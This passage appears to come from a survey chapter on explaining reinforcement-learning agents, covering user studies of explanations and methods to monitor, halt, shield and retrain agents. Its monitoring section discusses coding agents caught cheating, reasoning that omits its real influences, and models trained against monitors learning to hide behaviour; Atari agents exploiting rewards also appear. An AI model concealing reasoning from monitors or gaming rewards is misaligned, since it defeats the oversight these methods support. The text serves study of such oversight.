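Before recruiting people, a builder can test whether an explanation helps anyone predict the agent by giving the explanation to a language model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that looks for odd behaviour in language models and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misjudged the range of a small function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the errors.

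Thousands of such experiments provide questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues showed a second AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They then let it use one of three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk.

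The reason they give is that the tools' output almost always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. One tool explicitly stated that the first caused the second in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour. Similarly, a robot that reports "wet floor" and "short corridor" side by side doesn't tell its supervisor how the floor affects its choice of route. The supervisor could use a statement such as "I would take the long corridor if the floor were any wetter", and an engineer could check it.

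### Giving people a task

An explanation that works for a language model may not help a supervisor at the end of a shift, who may read less carefully and remember less. Few researchers test whether their explanations help people. Only 16 of the 74 papers in the survey by Milani and colleagues included a study with users.

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, one of the more careful studies, Anderson and colleagues (2020) had 124 people in four groups watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars that split each action's value by source of reward, and one saw both the maps and the bars. Participants predicted the agent's next action and later described how they thought it made its decisions. According to the summary by Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations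 of agent behavior*, the saliency maps gave no clear advantage in prediction. In the descriptions, people who saw the reward bars, with or without the maps, showed significantly better understanding. The benefit of the maps alone fell just short of significance ($p = 0.086$, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

Combining the explanations demanded considerably more mental effort, and in some situations the people who saw all of them predicted the next action worse than the other groups did. This may be because a supervisor who sees both a heat map highlighting the wet patch and a table of gains and losses from each source of reward has to work out how the two fit together before predicting which corridor the agent will take next. Understanding how an agent generally weighs things is also a different skill from predicting one move, so a builder should test whichever skill the user needs.

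Huber and colleagues tried another combination. A policy summary is a collection of short clips chosen to show how an agent behaves. They compared two ways of choosing the clips, each with and without saliency maps. One way picks situations that the agent is likely to meet. The other, called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, picks varied situations where the choice of action matters most, judging by the action values. In the simplest version of this idea, the importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action:

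$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The gap between the values of the short and long corridors is only 0.439 at the robot's usual junction. It grows to about 10.8 on a floor where the robot has a 50% chance of slipping, because the short corridor is then worth −6.95 and the long one 3.851. A summary of likely situations would mostly show the robot on dry floors. A summary of important situations would include the bad puddle.

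Participants judged which of two *Pac-Man* agents played better and tried to identify an agent's strategy. Those who saw the important situations did significantly better on both tasks. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, though there was some evidence that the maps helped people see what information an agent relied on. Choosing good examples therefore looks like a better use of a builder's limited time than adding saliency maps to ordinary ones.

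### Why satisfaction and trust are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is much easier than setting them a task. In the study by Huber and colleagues, asking would have given the right answer, because people were also more satisfied with the summaries that helped them. But researchers can't know whether satisfaction matches helpfulness unless they measure both.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured both. They trained four *Ms. Pac-Man* agents with different rewards: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, and losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of an agent's decisions and picked its goal from these four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation,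 then rated that kind from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Felt they understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected future rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, though it gave them hardly any information. They were "confident" or "very confident" in 220 of their 400 answers based on it, and about 28% of those answers were right. The reward summary came second in accuracy but last in every rating. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals, which suggests that people misread the maps in a consistent way. Greater confidence generally went with greater accuracy only for the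 video.

The ranking of the methods deserves less weight than the mismatch between people's confidence and their accuracy, which the study's limitations don't explain. Towers had helped to develop the two most accurate methods, and a question about long-term goals favours explanations about the future over those about the next action. The reward summary owed most of its success to the agent whose goal was to lose, which people could recognise from the minus signs alone. The study also had no comparison group without explanations.

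Ratings mislead because a fluent sentence is pleasant to read, and a person who has misunderstood it has no way of noticing. Higher trust is not always better either. A supervisor ought to trust a robot less after reading that it expects no slips on a visibly flooded floor. If we count a rise in trust as success, an explanation that reveals the robot's mistake scores worse than one that hides it.

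Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose measuring what people can do with an explanation. They distinguish debugging, where someone inspects an agent before or after it works, from teaming, where people and agents work together. Applied to the delivery robot, their main measures look like this:

| Measure | Task for the participant | Weakness |
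|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict which corridor the robot takes | With two corridors, guessing is right half the time |
| Goal | Pick the robot's reward from several descriptions | Someone has to train a robot for each one |
| Sub-goal | Say whether it is heading for the door or the charger | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Pick the change that would send it the other way | Useless if the explanation already gives the answer |
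| Joint result | Complete a day's deliveries with the robot | A team may do well without reading anything |
| Conflict | Avoid blocking the robot or repeating its work | Hard to count |

They also suggest timing people as a rough measure of effort. Every study should include a group that sees no explanation, since some tasks are easy without one. Gyevnar and Towers would also keep the ratings, because researchers can identify people who are confidently wrong by comparing ratings with performance. Rachum and colleagues recommend the same kind of study for comparing methods with very different outputs, such as a heat map and a paragraph.

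The right task for testing an explanation depends on what the user will do after seeing it, and builders often guess at that. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about AI systems that recommend drug doses or place students in courses. They listed 12 kinds of information that people wanted and 60 things they would do with it, from ringing a pharmacist to questioning the output. Some of the 60 are changes in what the person thinks. One doctor, asked what they would do after learning which variables the model used, could only answer that they would trust it more. That may accurately describe how people use explanations, but a builder should also ask what the doctor would then do differently, and whether that would be right.

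### Do explanations mainly make people rely on the agent?

The doctor's answer raises the serious objection that explanations may work mostly by reassuring people, who then accept whatever the agent does, including its mistakes. If so, adding explanations to a robot that is sometimes wrong would make the building less safe.

Some evidence supports this. Participants in the study by Towers and colleagues were often confident in answers that were no better than guesses. Eight expert players rated their trust in CausalXRL's explanations above 4 out of 5 after very few test questions. In the rescue-mission study described earlier, people couldn't reliably tell when a language model had invented part of an explanation, so the invented part could not have lowered their opinion of the explanation.

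In other studies, however, explanations helped people understand or assess an agent. Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations improved people's predictions without a significant effect on trust. In the study with the reverse world model, participants who saw the generated images trusted the agent more but were also much better at finding out why it had failed. Huber and colleagues cite work in which summaries of important situations helped people decide in which situations to trust an agent. Their own comparison task tested the same ability by asking people which of two players they would trust, and the better summaries helped people choose the better player.

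None of these studies settles the question, because none of them counted how often people accepted a wrong action with and without an explanation. The timing experiments in driving simulators couldn't have done so, as the car always drove sensibly. A study of the delivery robot would have to include bad choices on purpose. Suppose the robot chooses well on 80 trips and badly on 20, and a supervisor approves or rejects each choice:

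| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good choices approved (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Bad choices rejected (of 20) | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions in total | 76 | 78 |

With the explanations, the supervisor makes 8 fewer needless objections but lets 18 bad choices through instead of 12, which is two fewer mistakes overall. If letting a bad choice through is more than about 1.3 times as bad as objecting to a good one, the explanations have done harm, and for a robot that can fall on someone it surely is. The earlier objection would then be right about this robot, even though its explanations had passed a test of overall performance.

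A useful third group sees explanations of the same length and style taken from other trips. If this group approves as many bad choices as the group that sees the real explanations, the mere presence of an explanation is persuading people. If it approves more, the content of the real explanations is helping somewhat, and the builder can try to make the warning signs in them easier to see. I suspect that both effects are usually present and that their balance depends on how often the agent is wrong, but the studies so far can't show this.

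### Signs that an explanation is failing

- It predicts the policy well overall and badly in one kind of situation.
- It would fit the opposite action just as well, as "the floor is wet" does.
- Changing the cause it gives leaves the action as it was, with no second cause to account for that.
- A random change of the same size alters the action just as often.
- A planted cue changes the agent's choices, and its written reasons rarely mention the cue.
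- People who see it feel surer than people who don't, but score no better.
- People who see it approve more of the agent's mistakes.

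## Using explanations to monitor, stop and correct the agent

An explanation that passes these tests is useful only if a person or a program can act on it in time. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) say that meaningful human control requires people to understand how a system decides and to be able to intervene effectively. Autonomous systems can act faster than people react, so a supervisor has to leave the quickest interventions to a program.

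People can use explanations to monitor an agent or, with increasing degrees of intervention, to stop, redirect or retrain it. The form of an explanation should also suit its use. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recommend exhaustive explanations for developers inspecting a model in depth, but fast, clear and unobtrusive ones for people working beside a deployed agent.

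### Comparing forecasts with results

The delivery robot forecasts a 10% chance of slipping each time it enters the short corridor. Suppose a program logs every forecast and result, and after 40 crossings it has counted 8 slips where it expected 4. If the forecast were right, the probability of 8 or more slips would be

$$P(X \ge 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{40-k} \approx 0.04$$

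The forecast is therefore doubtful, and the error matters because at a slip rate of 20%, the short corridor is worth 1.48 and the long one 3.851. The program should pass the case to a person and send the robot down the long corridor in the meantime.

The robot shouldn't make that switch permanent by itself. The short corridor remains the better route up to a slip risk of 11.6%, and a true risk at that level would still produce 8 or more slips about 9% of the time. The cause may also be a leak that someone can fix. If the robot stays away, nobody finds out when the floor is dry again.

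Setting the alarm threshold involves a trade-off between missed problems and false alarms. If the true risk is 20%, a threshold of 8 slips misses the problem in 44% of batches of 40 crossings. A threshold of 7 misses it in only 29%, but raises the false alarm rate from 4% to 10%. False alarms also add up across a fleet. With the threshold at 8, a building with 25 robots whose forecasts are all correct would still have at least one alarm in about two thirds of rounds.

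*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the same compromise for an agent whose world model consists of readable rules. An alarm goes off when the model's predictions from a state are wrong on more than two consecutive visits. This threshold was chosen to miss few changes without raising too many false alarms. After an alarm, the agent resumes updating its policy and rules, which it had stopped doing. Three wrong predictions in a row are stronger evidence against a rule that predicts one definite result than against a forecast that already allows a one-in-ten chance of a different result.

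Some world models let us check their predictions after every step. DreamerV3 predicts a distribution over the next code before the image arrives, then computes another distribution from the image. The divergence between the two is the model's surprise. When the image leaves no doubt about what happened, the surprise equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that result. If the model gave a slip a 10% chance and the slip happens, the surprise is 2.3. For an event given a one-in-a-thousand chance, it is 6.9. *Worth Remembering* (2026) notes that this kind of divergence can reveal when a deployed agent's surroundings have changed. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used surprise to reduce the effect of noisy inputs on agents built on DreamerV3 and on another world model, Cosmos. In simulated driving tasks, their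 agents held up better under noise than the baselines.

Surprise is an imperfect measure of danger. A harmless new poster on the wall may cause high surprise, while clear oil on the floor causes none until the robot falls. If the slip rate creeps up from 10% to 20%, no single step is very surprising, so the builder also needs the running count of slips.

If the robot's own world model keeps learning, its forecast may rise along with the slip rate, and the alarm may never go off. Check-VLA, a system covered in the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), avoids this by checking planned actions against a separately trained world model whose parameters stay fixed. A poor world model can also cause false alarms. Lu and colleagues found that some strong *Pong* agents had world models in which balls vanished, and an alarm based on such a model could go off while the agent was playing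 well.

### Warning before the failure

The program counts a slip only after it happens, so the robot has already fallen eight times when the count reaches eight. A monitor that predicts the result of the next action can warn earlier. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that such a monitor's value depends on how accurate its model is and how long the model takes to run.

*ReAP* (2026) combines both approaches on a real robot arm. One part detects signs of failure in the present state, another predicts the consequences of the robot's next action, and either can raise an alarm. The combination was tested on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed and successful runs, for which guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.713 when the robot folded cloth, 0.800 when it picked up cubes and 0.900 when it stacked plates, and was the best or joint best of the methods compared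 on all three tasks. The detector took about 10 milliseconds and the predictor took 81, while the robot's policy took 67 to choose an action. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel 8 centimetres before the prediction was ready.

The robot also needs a way to respond to an alarm. *RoboMonitor* (2026) connects its monitor to recovery routines that people wrote in advance. In 40 real trials of a packing task, it detected 15 of 18 failures with no false alarms, and the robot recovered from 13 of the failures it detected. Each check took up to 200 milliseconds, which is fast enough for repacking a reel but may be too slow to prevent a fall.

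*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends writing down five things for every monitored condition. For the corridor they could be:

- the assumption: the risk of slipping is below 11.6%
- the signal: slips in the last 40 crossings, updated after each trip
- the threshold: 8 slips
- the response and its deadline: take the long corridor, starting with the next trip
- the authority: the building supervisor, who decides when the robot may go back

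*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) lists responses both gentler and more drastic than this: a limited number of retries, a return to an earlier safe state, a request for human approval and a forced stop. The builder also has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. For example, if the log stops recording slips, the count stays at zero and the corridor appears safe.

These alarms show that something is wrong but often don't show what. The agent's explanation helps find the cause. If the explanation is "I expected a dry floor", the supervisor can check the camera or mop the floor. If it is "I expected a 10% risk and accepted it", the engineer can check the reward.

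### Reading what the agent writes

If the robot writes a reason before it acts, a monitor, usually another language model, can read that reason as well as the log of actions. The monitor can see in the log that the robot entered the short corridor, and may read in the robot's text that it did so because of a sign on the wall. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with coding agents in which monitors detected cheating more effectively when they could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and outputs.

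Fu and colleagues distinguish monitorability from faithfulness. A text is monitorable if a reader can reliably detect a particular behaviour from it, even if it does not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. For example, a supervisor who only needs to know whether signs influence the robot could use a text that mentions the sign and gets everything else wrong.

The team tried three methods of training models to write more informative texts. They built pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version contained an extra element, such as a suggested answer or another piece of evidence. In two of the methods, a model learned from a copy of itself that was given extra guidance to describe the added element's role. The third used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on separate assessments of the model's reasoning and its answer. All three methods generally raised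 the monitorability scores, by amounts that varied with the model and the monitor.

The scores need careful reading, because a monitor can get credit for "detecting" an influence that made no difference. Let $p_0$ be how often the behaviour occurs without the added element, $p_1$ how often it occurs with it, and $T$ the share of the latter cases that the monitor flags. Fu and colleagues define $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ and prove that the monitor's detection rate $r_c$, on the cases that the element really caused, satisfies

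$$\frac{T + R - 1}{R} \;\le\; r_c \;\le\; \frac{T}{R}$$

with both limits cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the robot takes the short corridor on 10 of 100 trips without the sign and on 50 of 100 with it. The monitor flags 30 of those 50. Then $R = 0.8$ and $T = 0.6$, so the monitor catches between 50% and 75% of the choices that the sign caused. If the robot had taken the short corridor on 30 trips without any sign, the same 30 flags would be compatible with any detection rate from 0 to 100%.

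An earlier standard measure gives only the upper limit. For one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, training raised the upper-limit score by 12.45 points on one type of task and lowered the lower-limit score by 6.22. Fu and colleagues therefore say that higher scores alone do not show that the monitor catches more of the cases that matter.

If the robot's text leaves out the sign, as such texts often do, this kind of monitor raises no alert, and the supervisor may take that to mean nothing is wrong. Training can make this worse, since earlier work cited by Fu and colleagues found that optimising a model against a monitor can encourage the model to hide the behaviour. The builder should therefore keep the action log and the forecast alarms running. Speed also limits this kind of monitor, because the text has to be written and read before the robot enters the corridor.

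### Shields that block unsafe actions

A *shield* is a program between the policy and the motors that blocks actions whose risk is too high. It doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. The designer supplies a model of the surroundings, a definition of an accident and a limit $\epsilon$ on the acceptable risk, and the program works out in advance the risk of each action in each state:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s', h-1)$$

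Here $h$ is the number of steps to look ahead, and $\text{risk}(s', h-1)$ is the chance of an accident in the remaining steps if the agent takes the safest available action from then on. For the short corridor, the sum is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$.

The finished shield is typically a large table of permitted actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls it a sort of black box for its user, who learns that an action is unsafe but not why. It suggests adding a language model or replacing the table with a decision tree. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed the second idea. They first sort the states into four categories, shown here for the delivery robot with a risk limit of 5%:

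| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the limit | The robot is inside the long corridor |
| Critical | Some actions exceed the limit | At the junction, the shield blocks the short corridor |
| Dangerous | Every action exceeds the limit | The long corridor is closed and the robot can't wait |
| Unsafe | The accident has happened | The robot is on the floor |

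In a dangerous state, their shield permits only the least risky action. Other designs use a fixed fallback, such as braking.

The explanation then has three levels. In one example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle and a person asks why it may not keep its speed. The first tree shows that the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second covers the states in that category and shows that only braking is allowed, because the distance is under 5 metres. The third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would be 2 metres away at the next step and would then collide within two more steps, even if it braked.

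When the risk depends on chance, the third level collects the most probable routes to an accident until their combined probability exceeds the limit. Rieder and colleagues tested this with a limit of 7.5% on a grid of ice with holes, where the agent could slip in another direction on each move. The shield blocked a move north from one square, and the tree listed routes into a hole with a combined probability of 8%. This is useful to a supervisor because it shows how small an error in the model would reverse the decision.

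Splitting the explanation into a hierarchy of decision trees keeps each piece short. The table for the largest motorway task had 232,216 entries. A single decision tree for it had 555 nodes, compared with 57 for the first-level tree and an average of about 45 for a second-level tree. For the simplest motorway task, one tree of 7 nodes was enough, and the hierarchy did not reduce the size. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and left a user study for later, so it is not yet known whether people read a 57-node tree correctly.

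The trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly, but they explain only why an action is blocked, not why the policy chose it. Any error in the model also affects them. Suppose the limit is 15%, the model puts the risk of slipping at 10% and the true risk is 20%. The shield lets the robot into the short corridor, and all three levels of explanation would correctly show why it did. Finding the mistake would require comparing the model's forecasts with actual results.

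Slow explanations matter less here than elsewhere because the shield can look up a decision without them. Each tree for the ice grids took about two seconds to compute, which is too slow for a moving robot but fine for a supervisor who asks afterwards. The risk limit can be misunderstood because it applies to single decisions. A robot that accepts a 5% risk of falling on each of 20 trips has a 64% chance of falling at least once.

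### Halting an agent on its stated thoughts

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, showed that a program could stop an agent because of thoughts the agent had written. They trained the agent in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms in which it carries out written missions such as fetching a ball. The agent learned from a million demonstrations that paired every action with a short thought, such as "open red door to explore". One network wrote the thought, and another chose an action based on the thought, the mission and what the agent could see.

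Hu and Clune checked the agent's actions other than moving around, such as picking something up, and found that it had stated nearly all of them beforehand, even in missions much harder than those it had trained on. They then halted the agent whenever a thought revealed a forbidden plan. In three separate tests, they forbade touching anything red, picking up balls, and picking up the object the mission asked for. Halting eliminated almost all the forbidden behaviour, and changing the rules required no retraining.

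These conditions were unusually favourable because fixed rules had translated the internal steps of a hand-written solver into the thoughts. Thought and action therefore matched in the demonstrations, apart from some noise that Hu and Clune added. People who think aloud are less consistent, and Hu and Clune warn that an agent trained on recordings of people might learn to give false but persuasive rationalisations. They also say the method is not a comprehensive safety solution for real systems.

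Later work applied the idea to large language models, which write out long reasoning without a solver to copy from. Researchers moved from asking whether an agent can be stopped based on what it writes to asking how often its writing contains the warning. The bounds in *Learning to Be Monitored* address this second question, as does MonitorBench, a 2026 collection of monitoring tasks on which Fu and colleagues tested their models.

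A halted agent does not finish its task, so a builder should count needless halts as well as prevented accidents. A robot that freezes halfway along a corridor can also block a fire exit, so the halt command should send it somewhere safe. The program must also receive the thought before the motors start, or it can only record what went wrong.

### Redirecting the agent

A supervisor who knows why the robot chooses a corridor can often change its choice without modifying the policy. The mildest method is to change the surroundings. If the robot takes the long corridor because the short one is wet, someone can dry the floor. When the explanation is wrong, this method fails, which is annoying but harmless. For example, a supervisor who wrongly believes the robot follows the rule "after six, take the long corridor" might reset its clock and see no change in its route.

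The supervisor can also change a readable value inside the agent. Raising the predicted risk from 10% to 12% is enough to send the robot the other way. An override like this should expire, or the robot will keep avoiding the corridor after the floor has dried.

Stated plans offer a third method. When Hu and Clune replaced their agent's thoughts with the solver's, it completed nearly all the missions, including the hardest ones, so most of its failures came from poor plans rather than how it carried them out. Reading the thoughts also helped them find a fault during development. An early version performed well in training but got stuck in tests, alternating between wrong plans. In training it had always received the solver's correct thoughts, so it had never practised recovering from a mistake. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own.

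### Repairing the *Pong* agent

Correcting some faults requires changing what information the agent can use. As described earlier, the concept-based *Pong* agent that Delfosse and colleagues examined had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In a recorded game, the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been more reliable to follow.

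The team tested this with two altered games, one in which the opponent was invisible and one in which it stopped moving after returning the ball. When the opponent was invisible, both the concept-based agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play.

After it was retrained without the opponent among its concepts, the agent could play *Pong* whether or not the opponent was visible. In the normal game it averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before the repair, so it evidently did not need to know where its opponent was to win, and the shortcut had brought no advantage there.

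Two follow-up papers qualify this success. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that describing a game in terms of objects does not break the correlation between paddle and ball. It proposes extracting a causal model so that the agent can find the right variable itself, whereas in the original repair a person had to notice the fault and know which object was irrelevant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) warns that a lower score in an altered game does not prove that an agent relied on a shortcut, since the agent may adapt badly to change. The concept-based agent's tree supplied the missing evidence of a shortcut, but a deep network has no such tree to inspect.

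*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a repair that doesn't need readable concepts. Its training method learns cautiously from another player's recorded games when hidden factors may have influenced that player. In *Pong*, the resulting policy tracked the ball even though the recorded player had kept checking the opponent and the scoreboard. The method outperformed standard training in all 12 modified Atari games tested.

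Removing the wrong concept can hurt an agent's performance. Delfosse and colleagues chose by hand which concepts to keep for each of nine games. In *Boxing*, agents with the reduced list scored 69.0, compared with 97.1 for agents with the full list.

The same team corrected other agents by adding rewards based on the readable concepts. In *Kangaroo*, agents stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys, which earned more points than climbing up to rescue the young kangaroo. An extra reward for moving towards it led them to complete the level. *Skiing* took two attempts. The first extra reward was based on the distance to the flags that mark each gate, and the agent learned to stop between them. Adding a reward for speed got it moving again. The diagnosis was right in each case, but the first *Skiing* correction created a new fault, so anyone who makes such a change should watch the agent again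 afterwards.

### Retraining from the steps that mattered

An explanation can also show where an agent needs more practice. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first trains a second network to find the steps where the agent's choice matters. At each step, this network may replace the agent's action with a random one. It receives the agent's reward plus a small bonus for every replacement, so it learns to replace actions only where this is harmless. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. For a parcel-delivery robot, these would include the junction with the wet corridor but not a straight stretch of empty hallway.

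The agent then resumes training. Some episodes begin at the usual starting point and others at a critical step, with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Starting a quarter or half of the episodes at critical steps worked best. In a simulated driving task, this raised the agent's reward from 10.30 to 17.03.

*RICE* is one of the few studies to measure the effect of a bad explanation. When randomly chosen steps replaced the critical ones, the driving reward rose only to 11.72. In a network-defence task, where rewards are negative, the real explanation improved the agent's reward from −23.64 to −20.02, but the random one lowered it to −25.94. In four simpler movement tasks, the choice of steps made little difference. A good explanation can also hurt if the developer relies on it too heavily. When every episode began at a critical step and there was no reward for exploring, the driving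 agent's reward fell to 7.62 because the agent had overfitted to those situations.

The method needs a simulator that can restart from any state and an agent that already reaches most of the situations a good agent would meet. Practising a critical step doesn't always help, because the agent may already choose correctly there.

Airbus researchers have tried a lighter version, described in a July 2026 article from the IET, a British engineering institution. Their agents adjusted how much they explored using signals such as the gap between the best and worst action values, which is also used in summaries of important situations. In very basic tasks, agents with the best settings learned faster and more consistently than agents with a fixed exploration schedule. Other combinations of signals did not help, and the best choice varied with the task and the algorithm.

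Sometimes the world model needs correcting rather than the policy. *Memento 3* (2026) keeps its world model as a readable rulebook with matching program code. When the predicted path of a *Pong* ball or paddle differs from the observed one, the system uses the difference to revise both the rulebook and the code. An engineer can read what changed. The revised model still made some errors about how the paddles move.

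### Moving rewards to the events that explain them

Long delays between actions and rewards make it hard for an agent to learn which actions led to a success. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery reward of 10 that arrives 30 steps after the robot charged its battery counts for only 0.42 at the moment of charging, even if the delivery would have failed without the charge. The agent can still learn the connection, but it needs more trips as the delay grows.

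*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, October 2026) proposes using explanations to assign credit. Its Explanatory World Model looks back over an episode instead of predicting the next state. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiments, reads the record of the episode, names the earlier events that plausibly contributed to each outcome, and gives each event a weight between 0 and 1. It may cite only events that occurred in the episode.

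A separate program then moves the reward. It drops events whose weight is below a threshold and divides the reward among the others in proportion to their weights:

$$\text{share of event } c = m \cdot \frac{w_c}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}}$$

where $m$ is the reward to be moved. Suppose the robot earns 10 for a delivery, and the language model gives a weight of 0.6 to charging the battery and 0.2 to picking up the right parcel. Charging receives $10 \times 0.6/0.8 = 7.5$ and the parcel receives $10 \times 0.2/0.8 = 2.5$. The total is still 10.

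If the record also explains why the robot was able to charge, the program repeats the process and passes the 7.5 on to those earlier events. It stops when it reaches a set depth, when an event has no explanation or when the amount becomes too small. One call to the language model produces the explanations for a whole episode. They describe only how events led to one another, so the developer can reuse them with other depths or rewards.

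An example from Crafter, a survival game about gathering materials and making tools, shows why the depth matters. The player collected wood, made a wooden sword and mined stone, and received the whole reward of 4.00 points at the end of the episode. The first round of explanations moved the points to those three achievements. The second moved them to the actions that had made those achievements possible, including placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had received nothing in the first round. Collecting wood ended up with the largest share, between 1.6 and 1.8 points, because several later achievements depended on it.

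For the main Crafter experiment, Corcoll and colleagues again delivered the reward for technological achievements in one sum at the end of each episode, and used a single round of explanations. They capped episodes at 150, 300, 500 or 1,000 steps. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly did better than random play at any length. LaRe, an earlier method in which a language model helps construct the reward signal, learned something, but the new method beat LaRe at every length. Their scores were close at 150 steps, and the new method's was about twice as high at 1,000.

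In WordCraft, where players combine items to create new ones, all the methods solved puzzles that needed two combinations. On puzzles that needed three, the new method scored close to a version given the true recipes, while PPO and LaRe learned very little.

The explanations draw on the language model's prior knowledge, for instance that a pickaxe requires wood. When Corcoll and colleagues hid the names of the films or videos in two recommendation tasks, the method did worse than ordinary training with a reward at every step. A language model given only "item 4071" has little basis for an explanation, and the same would apply if it were given a robot's log that contained only coordinates.

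Another experiment turned an explanation into something close to a shield. In a simulated video service, a rule hidden from the agent made users leave when the recommendations became repetitive. The explanations suggested a rule against recommending a video that shared a tag with any of the last five. Enforcing this rule raised the average return from 3.77 to 6.74. Extending it to the user's whole session raised the return to 13.25, compared with 15.65 for the true rule. Even an approximate explanation helped, though the extended rule excluded some good videos and reduced the reward per recommendation.

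Keeping the total reward constant does not guarantee that the agent will want the same things as before. The guarantee concerns the sum without discounting, and most agents discount. The two corridors show the difference:

| Where the delivery reward goes | Value of short corridor | Value of long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the door, as before | 4.29 | 3.851 |
| Choosing the corridor | 5.19 | 6.561 |
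| Events before the junction | −3.81 | −3.439 |

In the second row, the robot receives the 10 points at the junction on every trip that ends in a delivery. The delay no longer reduces them, so the robot takes the safe corridor. In the third row, the language model has credited only the charging and the parcel. At the junction the robot has already received everything it will get for the delivery, and both corridors now only lose it points. It takes the long corridor because that loses fewer, and it would park instead if parking lost no points. When an explanation leaves out a decision, the agent therefore gets no reward for making that decision well.

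A developer can catch such mistakes by measuring the retrained agent on the original reward. Speed matters less here than in monitoring because the language model runs after the episode ends. But each new episode needs another call to the model, and training can involve tens of thousands of episodes.

These explanations also differ from most of the others in explaining why the delivery succeeded, and the language model produces them without examining the policy. "The delivery succeeded because the robot had charged its battery" may be true even if the robot stopped at the charger by chance.
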